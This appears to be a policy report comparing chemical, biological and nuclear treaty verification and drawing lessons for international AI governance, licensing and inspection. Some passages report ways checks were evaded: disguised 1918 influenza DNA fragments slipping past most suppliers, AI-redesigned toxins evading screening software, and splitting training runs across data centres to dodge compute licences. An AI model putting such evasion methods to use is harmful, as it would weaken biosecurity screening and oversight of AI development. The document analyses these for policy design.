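These visits are rare. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, about 170 in the fourth group, where more than 4,000 plants were open to inspection. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 24 years. The treaty also limits any one country to 20 inspections a year in the last two groups combined. If a country has 1,000 such plants, each has at most a 2% chance of a visit in a given year. A government that wanted to misuse one of them for a few months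 could reasonably expect to avoid detection, unless something else drew attention to the plant.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections are supposed to deal with that problem. Any treaty member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

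The accused state may get only 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, although they can check vehicles leaving in the meantime. A state that is cheating might therefore have five days to remove evidence.

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, though members have had reasons to consider one. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) noted in February that the United States believes Russia has an undeclared chemical weapons programme, and that Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using choking agents or riot-control agents thousands of times. By then, members had only issued statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Council and formally asked Russia for clarification, without opening an investigation.

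A government that requests an inspection risks having to reveal how it learned about the site and facing a demand for an inspection in return. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. A 1998 US law further weakens the power to demand inspections by letting the president refuse one on national security grounds, even though the treaty allows no refusal.

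Suppose a challenge inspection would find a hidden plant 60% of the time, but governments would request an inspection in only 1 case out of 20. A country hiding a plant would then have a 3% chance of being caught this way. Better instruments could raise the 60%, but even perfect ones would raise the overall chance only to 5%.

American and Russian negotiators avoided this problem in their nuclear treaties. New START, which took effect in 2011, gave each side a quota of 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspections were routine, so requesting one did not imply an accusation, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Those inspections covered only bases and facilities named in the treaty, so they would not have found a secret one. For data centres, a quota would probably be used more often than a right to challenge inspections, but negotiators would have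 to let inspectors use some of it at undeclared sites.

### How a firm keeps its secrets

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The treaty therefore includes rules for managed access, which let inspectors see enough to check compliance while the inspected party protects unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, the inspected party can put away documents, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit any chemical analysis to whether the treaty's listed chemicals are present. The OPCW's instruments have a mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hides all other results.

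If the inspected state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Inspectors can also agree to enter only some of the rooms in a building, as long as they choose them at random. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and a secret laboratory occupies two. If the inspectors enter 10 rooms, the chance that they find at least one of the two is

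1 − (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 44%.

If inspectors enter 20 rooms, the chance of discovering a violation rises to 76%. The firm keeps half of its rooms closed, but if it is cheating, it must still expect to be caught.

AI companies would ask for similar protection. Managed access should work well for a limit on training compute, because whether a data centre exceeded the limit is a yes-or-no question, like whether a sample contains sarin. The operator could hide its code and data as long as inspectors could verify the total compute used. Managed access would work less well for a rule about how a company trains its models, because inspectors would have to examine the training method, which is the company's most valuable secret. Where a test can show whether a company complied, confidential computing could keep the model's weights hidden from the inspector.

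### The stockpiles that governments declared

The OPCW has done very well at overseeing the destruction of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, and the OPCW reports that 72,304 tonnes have been destroyed worldwide since 1997. OPCW inspectors watched the work at the destruction plants and checked what went in.

About 97% of that total came from two countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the American stockpile at nearly 30,000 tonnes and the Russian one at roughly 40,000. The United States had ten years from 1997 to destroy its stockpile, but took 26.

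Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990, before the treaty existed, to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had. The inspectors therefore only had to let each government see that the other was keeping its promise. That is valuable, but much easier than disarming a government that wants to cheat and keep its weapons.

The total also does not count any weapons that governments did not declare. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

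### Syria before and after Assad

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal for President Bashar al-Assad's government to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and foreign ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country during the civil war.

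Syria's chemical weapons programme appeared to be gone by 2016. But OPCW investigations later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The attacks included one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine in Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

From 2014, the inspectors repeatedly told the OPCW's members that they could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete. They knew it had gaps but not where the missing weapons were, and they could hardly search a country at war against its government's wishes. Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021, four years after the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun.

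Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that its staff had visited 20 locations in a year and had received more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May the inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Syria then corrected its declaration. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September, lists an additional production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian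 state news agency that inspectors were still finding suspected weapons equipment in early November.

Even a cooperative government may never produce a complete declaration of its chemical weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a 100% accurate declaration. Israeli air strikes had complicated the search, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the war with Iran.

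The chlorine attack at Douma exposed another limit of routine inspection. The treaty bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but chlorine is on none of its schedules because waterworks worldwide use it to purify water. Routine inspectors do not track it, and trying to would be pointless. Rules that forbid only certain uses of general-purpose AI models face the same difficulty.

### A ban without inspectors

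The Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from developing, making or keeping microbes and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members are supposed to report every year on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but many do not, and nobody checks the reports.

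Governments accepted such a weak biological weapons treaty partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and his advisers considered biological ones unreliable. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and dropping inspections from the treaty made a quick agreement possible.

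The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products. At its peak the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox among other diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Matthew Meselson of Harvard University and colleagues then went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone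 downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including chambers for testing how microbes spread through the air, but their hosts denied everything, and the visitors left more suspicious but without proof. The visits are some of the best evidence about what biological inspection can achieve, and they support both sides of the argument. The experts learned a lot by touring the right buildings, but they knew which buildings to ask for because a defector had told them.

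### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the biological treaty. By 2001 the draft ran to about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

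The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance. A country that cheated could leave a laboratory off the list or clean it before a visit, while honest members might gain false confidence. He also warned that inspections would put commercial secrets and biodefence work at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits because a single strain of microbe or a production method can be worth a lot of money. Inspectors in a military laboratory might learn which diseases soldiers had no vaccine against.

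Some evidence supported the doubt about detection. In a secret project called Bacchus, the Pentagon had recently built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to grow harmless bacteria similar to anthrax, apparently without arousing suspicion. A hostile state could do the same. But newspapers did not reveal Bacchus and related projects until September 2001, and critics of the American decision suspected that the United States also wanted to keep its own biodefence work secret.

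European supporters of the protocol wanted regular declarations and visits so that governments would have something specific to ask about and a violator would have to maintain a convincing cover story for years. They never expected the protocol to catch every violator. Their aim seems reasonable, because even a 20% chance of detection could make a small programme not worth the trouble, though it would not satisfy a country that relied on the treaty for its security.

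### Where the biological talks stand

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to discuss how to strengthen the treaty. Compliance and verification were among its seven topics. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a collection of Richard Guthrie's daily reports, describes the group's meeting in Geneva in August 2026. By then delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of a final report. But the group decides by consensus, so one government can block the whole document, and agreement on individual paragraphs doesn't bind anyone until all of them are settled.

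The remaining disagreements include an old one over "legally-binding" verification. American delegates questioned references to it, while India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all members. Russia and Iran had also raised objections at recent sessions. Negotiators did agree on nearly all the points that future talks on verification should cover, but those talks would take place in another working group, so even complete success in the current negotiations would not start laboratory inspections.

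The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and members would have to start again. According to SIPRI, the United States has invited other countries to join an initiative to use AI to help monitor the treaty. Software might help detect unusual patterns in scientific papers, trade records or disease reports, but people would still have to visit laboratories.

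### Checks by the companies that sell DNA

With no inspectors to visit laboratories, some of the most useful biological checks happen at suppliers. Researchers often order DNA from companies that make it to their specification. Many of these companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If an order matches, an employee asks who the customer is and why they want it, and the company can refuse. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to apply common rules.

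Screening avoids much of what made the 2001 protocol unpopular. The supplier already sees the order, so it needs no access to the customer's laboratory, and there are far fewer suppliers than laboratories. Screening also works against individuals and small groups, which international inspectors mostly ignore.

Much of the screening of DNA orders is voluntary, and it can be easy to evade. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2023 with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had used simple tricks such as splitting up the sequence and adding harmless DNA. AI can disguise sequences more subtly. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported that they had used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software's makers improved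 it, about 3% of the versions most likely to work still got through. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so no supplier checks the order.

Most of these weaknesses have practical remedies. A law could require every supplier to screen, and suppliers could share information about suspicious orders so that a customer could not split an order for one virus among five companies. But a law in one country would leave suppliers elsewhere free to sell without checks.

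### Where inspection has gone furthest

Governments have accepted the most thorough inspections for nuclear material, which is scarce, measurable and fairly easy to separate from ordinary civilian activity. Chemicals only partly meet these conditions, and microbes barely meet them.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes, because few plants can make bomb material | Some ingredients are, but many are common | No, and a small sample can multiply |
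| Measurable | Yes, though small errors matter | Usually, because a sample identifies the chemical | Poorly, because today's quantity says little about next week's |
| Separable from civilian work | Mostly, because bombs need purer material than most reactors | Partly; sarin has almost no civilian use, but chlorine has many | Rarely, because vaccine research uses the same microbes and equipment |
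| Inspection in practice | Regular checks on nearly all material in most states without nuclear weapons | Occasional visits to declared plants; challenge inspections never used | None |

Separability may matter most, because it determines how likely an accusation is to be correct. Suppose there are 10,000 biological laboratories and plants, five of which hide weapons work, and inspectors flag four of those five along with 2% of the innocent sites. They would make four correct accusations and about 200 false ones, so only one in 51 would be correct. If their test wrongly flagged just one innocent site in 10,000, four of every five accusations would be correct. Finding enriched uranium at an undeclared site is close to that reliable as a sign of weapons work, but finding a tank of growing bacteria is not.

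An alternative explanation is that governments inspect whatever they have a strong interest in inspecting, and the technical difficulties are mostly excuses. A lot of evidence supports this. Plutonium is just as easy to measure in the United States as in Japan, yet only Japan must accept safeguards on all of it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, while many of its allies, who faced the same technical difficulties, were ready to go ahead with it. Syria is the clearest case. In 2026 inspectors found chemical weapons there that they had been unable to find for more than a decade. The treaty and the chemicals had not changed, but a new government wanted the weapons found.

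Politics alone doesn't explain, however, why governments created an inspectorate for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Many of the same governments negotiated over both during the 1990s, with much the same rivalries and alliances. The American chemical industry helped design inspections it could accept, while the drug industry resisted inspections, partly because a biological sample can reveal much more than a chemical one. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States ratified the chemical treaty under President Clinton and rejected the biological protocol under President George W. Bush.

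Three treaties are too few to separate the two explanations completely, but the explanations are fairly compatible. Technical conditions determine how much inspectors can learn and how many secrets an honest party must expose. Political interest determines whether governments will accept that exposure and act on what inspectors find. Inspection has worked best when it exposed few secrets and the governments concerned had already decided to comply, as with the American and Russian chemical stockpiles.

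### Which treaty each AI rule resembles

A cap on the largest training runs is closest to nuclear safeguards, because the chips needed for those runs are scarce and countable, even though they also have ordinary civilian uses. As training becomes cheaper and more sites can exceed the cap, enforcing it will become more like inspecting the chemical industry, where there are thousands of plants and too few inspectors.

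Duties to declare models, test them and protect their weights already resemble the rules for chemical plants. Negotiators could copy the graded thresholds and managed access in those rules, but they should not copy the inspection rate, which is so low that a site might go decades without a visit. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants, so inspectors could visit each developer several times a year.

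A ban on using AI for a particular purpose, such as designing a pathogen, most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention. The forbidden work needs the same models and computers as legitimate research, and an inspector could rarely tell the two apart from outside. Defectors and whistleblowers would probably reveal more violations than routine visits. Rules about copies of published or stolen model weights also resemble the convention, because weights, like microbes, are easy to reproduce.

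Cloud companies know their customers and already meter the use of their machines, so they could also check who rents large amounts of computing power and for what, much as DNA suppliers check their orders. But a customer could avoid these checks by splitting a job among several companies or buying its own chips, just as a laboratory can buy its own DNA synthesiser.

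## Combining national licences with international inspection

Nuclear power uses approval and inspection together. For Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor, for example, the Finnish government granted a construction licence in 2005 and an operating licence in 2019. Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority reviewed the plant's safety before each decision and still inspects it. Inspectors from the IAEA and the European Commission also visit the site, but to account for the fuel, and they cannot shut the reactor down over an unreliable pump. Their inspections have a separate purpose because the Finnish authority's approval does not prove to other governments that no plutonium is missing.

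The same division of labour could apply to AI:

| Question | Who answers it for nuclear power | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Is this safe enough to go ahead? | The national regulator | A national regulator, before training and before release |
| Has anyone diverted material or hidden an activity? | The IAEA | An international body that checks chips and large training runs |
| Is the national regulator doing its job? | Other governments and visiting experts, who can only advise | Nobody yet |

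The third question matters because good international inspection does not make up for poor national regulation. For years before 2011, the IAEA had concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. An IAEA team had reviewed the Japanese regulator in 2007 and recommended a clearer division of responsibilities, but it could not require Japan to make the change.

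Other countries could tolerate that arrangement because most of the harm from Fukushima fell on Japan. But if a careless regulator approves a dangerous AI model, people anywhere may be able to use it the same day. An international system for AI therefore has more reason to check the quality of national approvals.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would write the standards into its own law. The organisation would then certify the state, but not individual companies or models, if its law met the standards and it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues limit the proposal to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to take longer.

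In the version they describe in most detail, a certified state would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to develop and deploy any model above a compute threshold (they suggest 10²⁴ operations), and would have to send the regulator its plans before training. The second would cover the company itself and depend on its security and past conduct. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models.

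Under these example thresholds, a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence could host a training run that needs one. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might define data centres by their total computing speed instead, and watch for developers who split a run among several sites.

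Certified states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's civil aviation agency sets standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but individual governments decide which foreign airlines to let in. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded its rating of Mexico's oversight, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the international minimum.

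Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that another bear the burden. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. The bans would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to avoid enforcing them would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate.

They admit that the arrangement could unravel if an important market left. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from lax AI rules and earns $15 billion a year in profit from exports that involve AI. If certified states buy 80% of those exports, losing its certificate would cost the country $12 billion a year, so it has reason to comply. If a large market leaves and the share falls to 50%, the loss is only $7.5 billion a year, and the country does better by leaving too. The United States is the market most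 likely to trigger this, and few countries could afford to stop buying American AI.

National regulators would do the detailed inspection of companies, which would protect trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Small states could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to a lift company's regular inspections, which people find more credible than inspections by the lift's owner. The comparison points to a weakness in their own proposal, because the United States and China would each inspect their own companies.

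Aviation shows what can go wrong when countries accept another country's approval. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane in March 2019, shortly before the United States did.

Suppose a company trains a model on 32,000 chips for 90 days. The finished model can guide a small team of biologists through making a pathogen, but the company doesn't discover this in its own tests. In a certified country with a good regulator, the data centre reports the run, officials review the plans, and their testers find the danger and refuse the release. If the regulator is careless, the model goes on sale. The international organisation assesses regulators and does not test models, so it might not learn of the mistake until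 its next audit. Other governments could ban the model sooner, as they did with the 737 MAX, but a ban would do little if anyone could download the weights. In an uncertified country, the export ban might have kept the company from getting so many chips.

Certifying national rules would also be hard because they differ so much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions regulate much the same subjects but agree on little else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues would let states choose their own methods and judge them by results. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money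 laundering, similarly scores countries on 11 outcomes. Results would be harder to measure for AI, because catastrophes that a regulator has prevented are harder to count than prosecutions for money laundering.

### Four institutions tied together by chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines national approval and international inspection with a treaty on chips and a joint project to build frontier models.

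| Institution | What it would do | Where it would start |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Review training plans, raise security standards, audit data centres and eventually authorise releases | Duties to notify the government of large training runs and share test results |
| International AI Agency | Harmonise and monitor national rules, spread the benefits of AI and eventually inspect data centres | The existing network of government AI safety institutes |
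| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from countries without certified rules | US export controls, and a registry with a unique number for each chip |
| Allied partnership | Train frontier models in joint, closely guarded facilities | A pilot project of the United States, its allies and companies |

Access to chips is the main reward for joining each of these schemes. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country that refused it could not import them. Belfield thinks withholding chips could work because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control.

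National regulation would tighten in stages. Developers would first tell the government about a planned training run, then submit a written case that it was acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear plants do. Later they might also need the regulator's approval before starting the run, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. To find hidden runs, auditors could send puzzles to chips the operator had reported as idle, since a secretly busy chip would answer late. If 2% of those chips were busy, 200 random checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

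This scheme would put more obstacles in the way of the imagined model. An official could reject the safety case before training began, and audits could reveal whether the run had grown beyond the plan. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing its release. If the national regulator was careless, the International AI Agency could report that the country no longer met the standards. The country would then lose access to new chips, though the company would keep the 32,000 it had already bought.

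If the allied partnership had taken over all frontier training, officials from several countries would be close enough to notice the danger themselves. But they would also be responsible for the project's success, and no competing project would be left to expose its mistakes. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by large technology companies or a single state.

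The order of these steps creates a problem with China. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase. By then, China would have watched the United States and its allies restrict its chips and pool their research, and had years to build a rival supply chain. A treaty that relied on withholding chips would do little to constrain a country that could make its own. This sequence is better suited to preventing the spread of frontier AI to other countries than to calming the rivalry between the United States and China.

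Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Both are already happening to some extent. These trends matter less for the newest models if Belfield is right that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. A run of that size would use about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so it would be hard to hide.

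### Inspectors inside companies

Two of the major AI bills before Congress would combine approval with inspection inside the United States, but none of the major bills would create an international inspectorate. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

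Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, especially because the companies could offer them much better-paid jobs.

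The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast the capabilities of a developer's models grow, or the resources the developer uses to build them. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power could later become part of a treaty, because foreign inspectors could check it too. A limit on capability growth would be much harder for them to verify, since it depends on tests that both sides would have to agree on.

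The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the evaluators might not start work until autumn 2028.

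The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The original version came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan was among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that proposal would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and might have overridden several state laws on frontier AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Obernolte's version kept the aim of a single national framework, with duties that varied by the size of the developer.

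Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations by independent verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models. But it contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. A regulator that can block models without applying a fixed standard can respond quickly to new dangers, but unless it publishes its reasons, companies may not know in advance what would get a model blocked. Anthropic made this complaint about the order against Fable.

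Much also depends on how a law defines danger. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), did not count a risk as catastrophic if it came from information already publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's defence of Fable, that weaker models could produce the same results, would not have met that condition by itself. The clause prevents companies from excusing each new model by pointing to the last one, but it could lead a regulator to block a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get.

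Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could discover that the imagined model was dangerous before the company used it internally, and the commerce secretary could block it. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government could also block the model, but an independent organisation would have to discover the danger first. Neither bill could stop a company in another country from training the same model and publishing its weights.

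On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate asking for enforceable standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also wanted Congress to leave states free to go further. The SAFE AI Act comes close to meeting these requests, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the government standards.

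The White House has moved faster on audits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The accord that six companies signed in September already called for such auditors but created no legal duty, so a company that misses the deadline will be breaking only a promise unless the task force relies on some other power. Each company also has only about three weeks to find an auditor who understands frontier models and does not depend on the company for other work.

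### What could start first

National approval can begin long before international inspection. In the United States, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission was issuing construction permits by 1956. Full IAEA safeguards came only in the 1970s.

The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and critics argued for years that this made it a weak regulator. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The main AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. That is convenient because the department already tests models, but it risks repeating the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

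A national licence does not slow foreign rivals, and how much it reduces a country's lead depends on when the review happens. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a foreign one, and each new model takes six months of work. If the American developer has to stop work for a two-month review after every model, it completes only 18 months of work in two years, while the foreign developer completes 24 and catches up. If the review delayed only the public release, the American developer would lose sales but much less of its lead, since its researchers could keep using the model to build the next one.

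Some of the worst dangers arise from companies' internal use of AI, but a country that regulates this use strictly has more to lose if other countries don't. National approval may therefore increase the demand for international inspection, because a government that has restrained its own companies will want proof that its rivals have done the same.

National rules would also make inspection easier to set up. The IAEA relies on each state to keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and an AI inspectorate would need records of chips, training runs and test results that only national regulators could require. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and let others join later. They wanted governments to agree on the new organisation's structure within six months of a summit, which looks very optimistic given that no such organisation exists more than three years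 later.

### What governments say they want

Britain has made the most specific recent proposal. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

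The phrase "independent checks" could mean foreign inspectors, or only auditors whom companies choose and pay. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues assume that national law comes first, because an international body cannot certify a national regulator that does not exist.

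President Trump's statements in November left some room for an agreement, but not much. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) quoted him early in the month as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Inspection could in principle help to meet his condition about China, since verified limits on both countries would not put either behind, but Trump has not drawn that conclusion.

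China says it favours international rules and repeated its call for shared governance at the UN Security Council in September. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and an action plan China published at the same time gave the United Nations a central role. The plan contains much more about sharing technology with developing countries than about letting outsiders check what Chinese companies do. In it, China also objects to barriers that keep countries from getting AI technology, and both Trager and Belfield rely on such barriers for enforcement. China would probably want access to advanced chips in return for accepting inspectors, and American export controls exist largely to deny it those chips.
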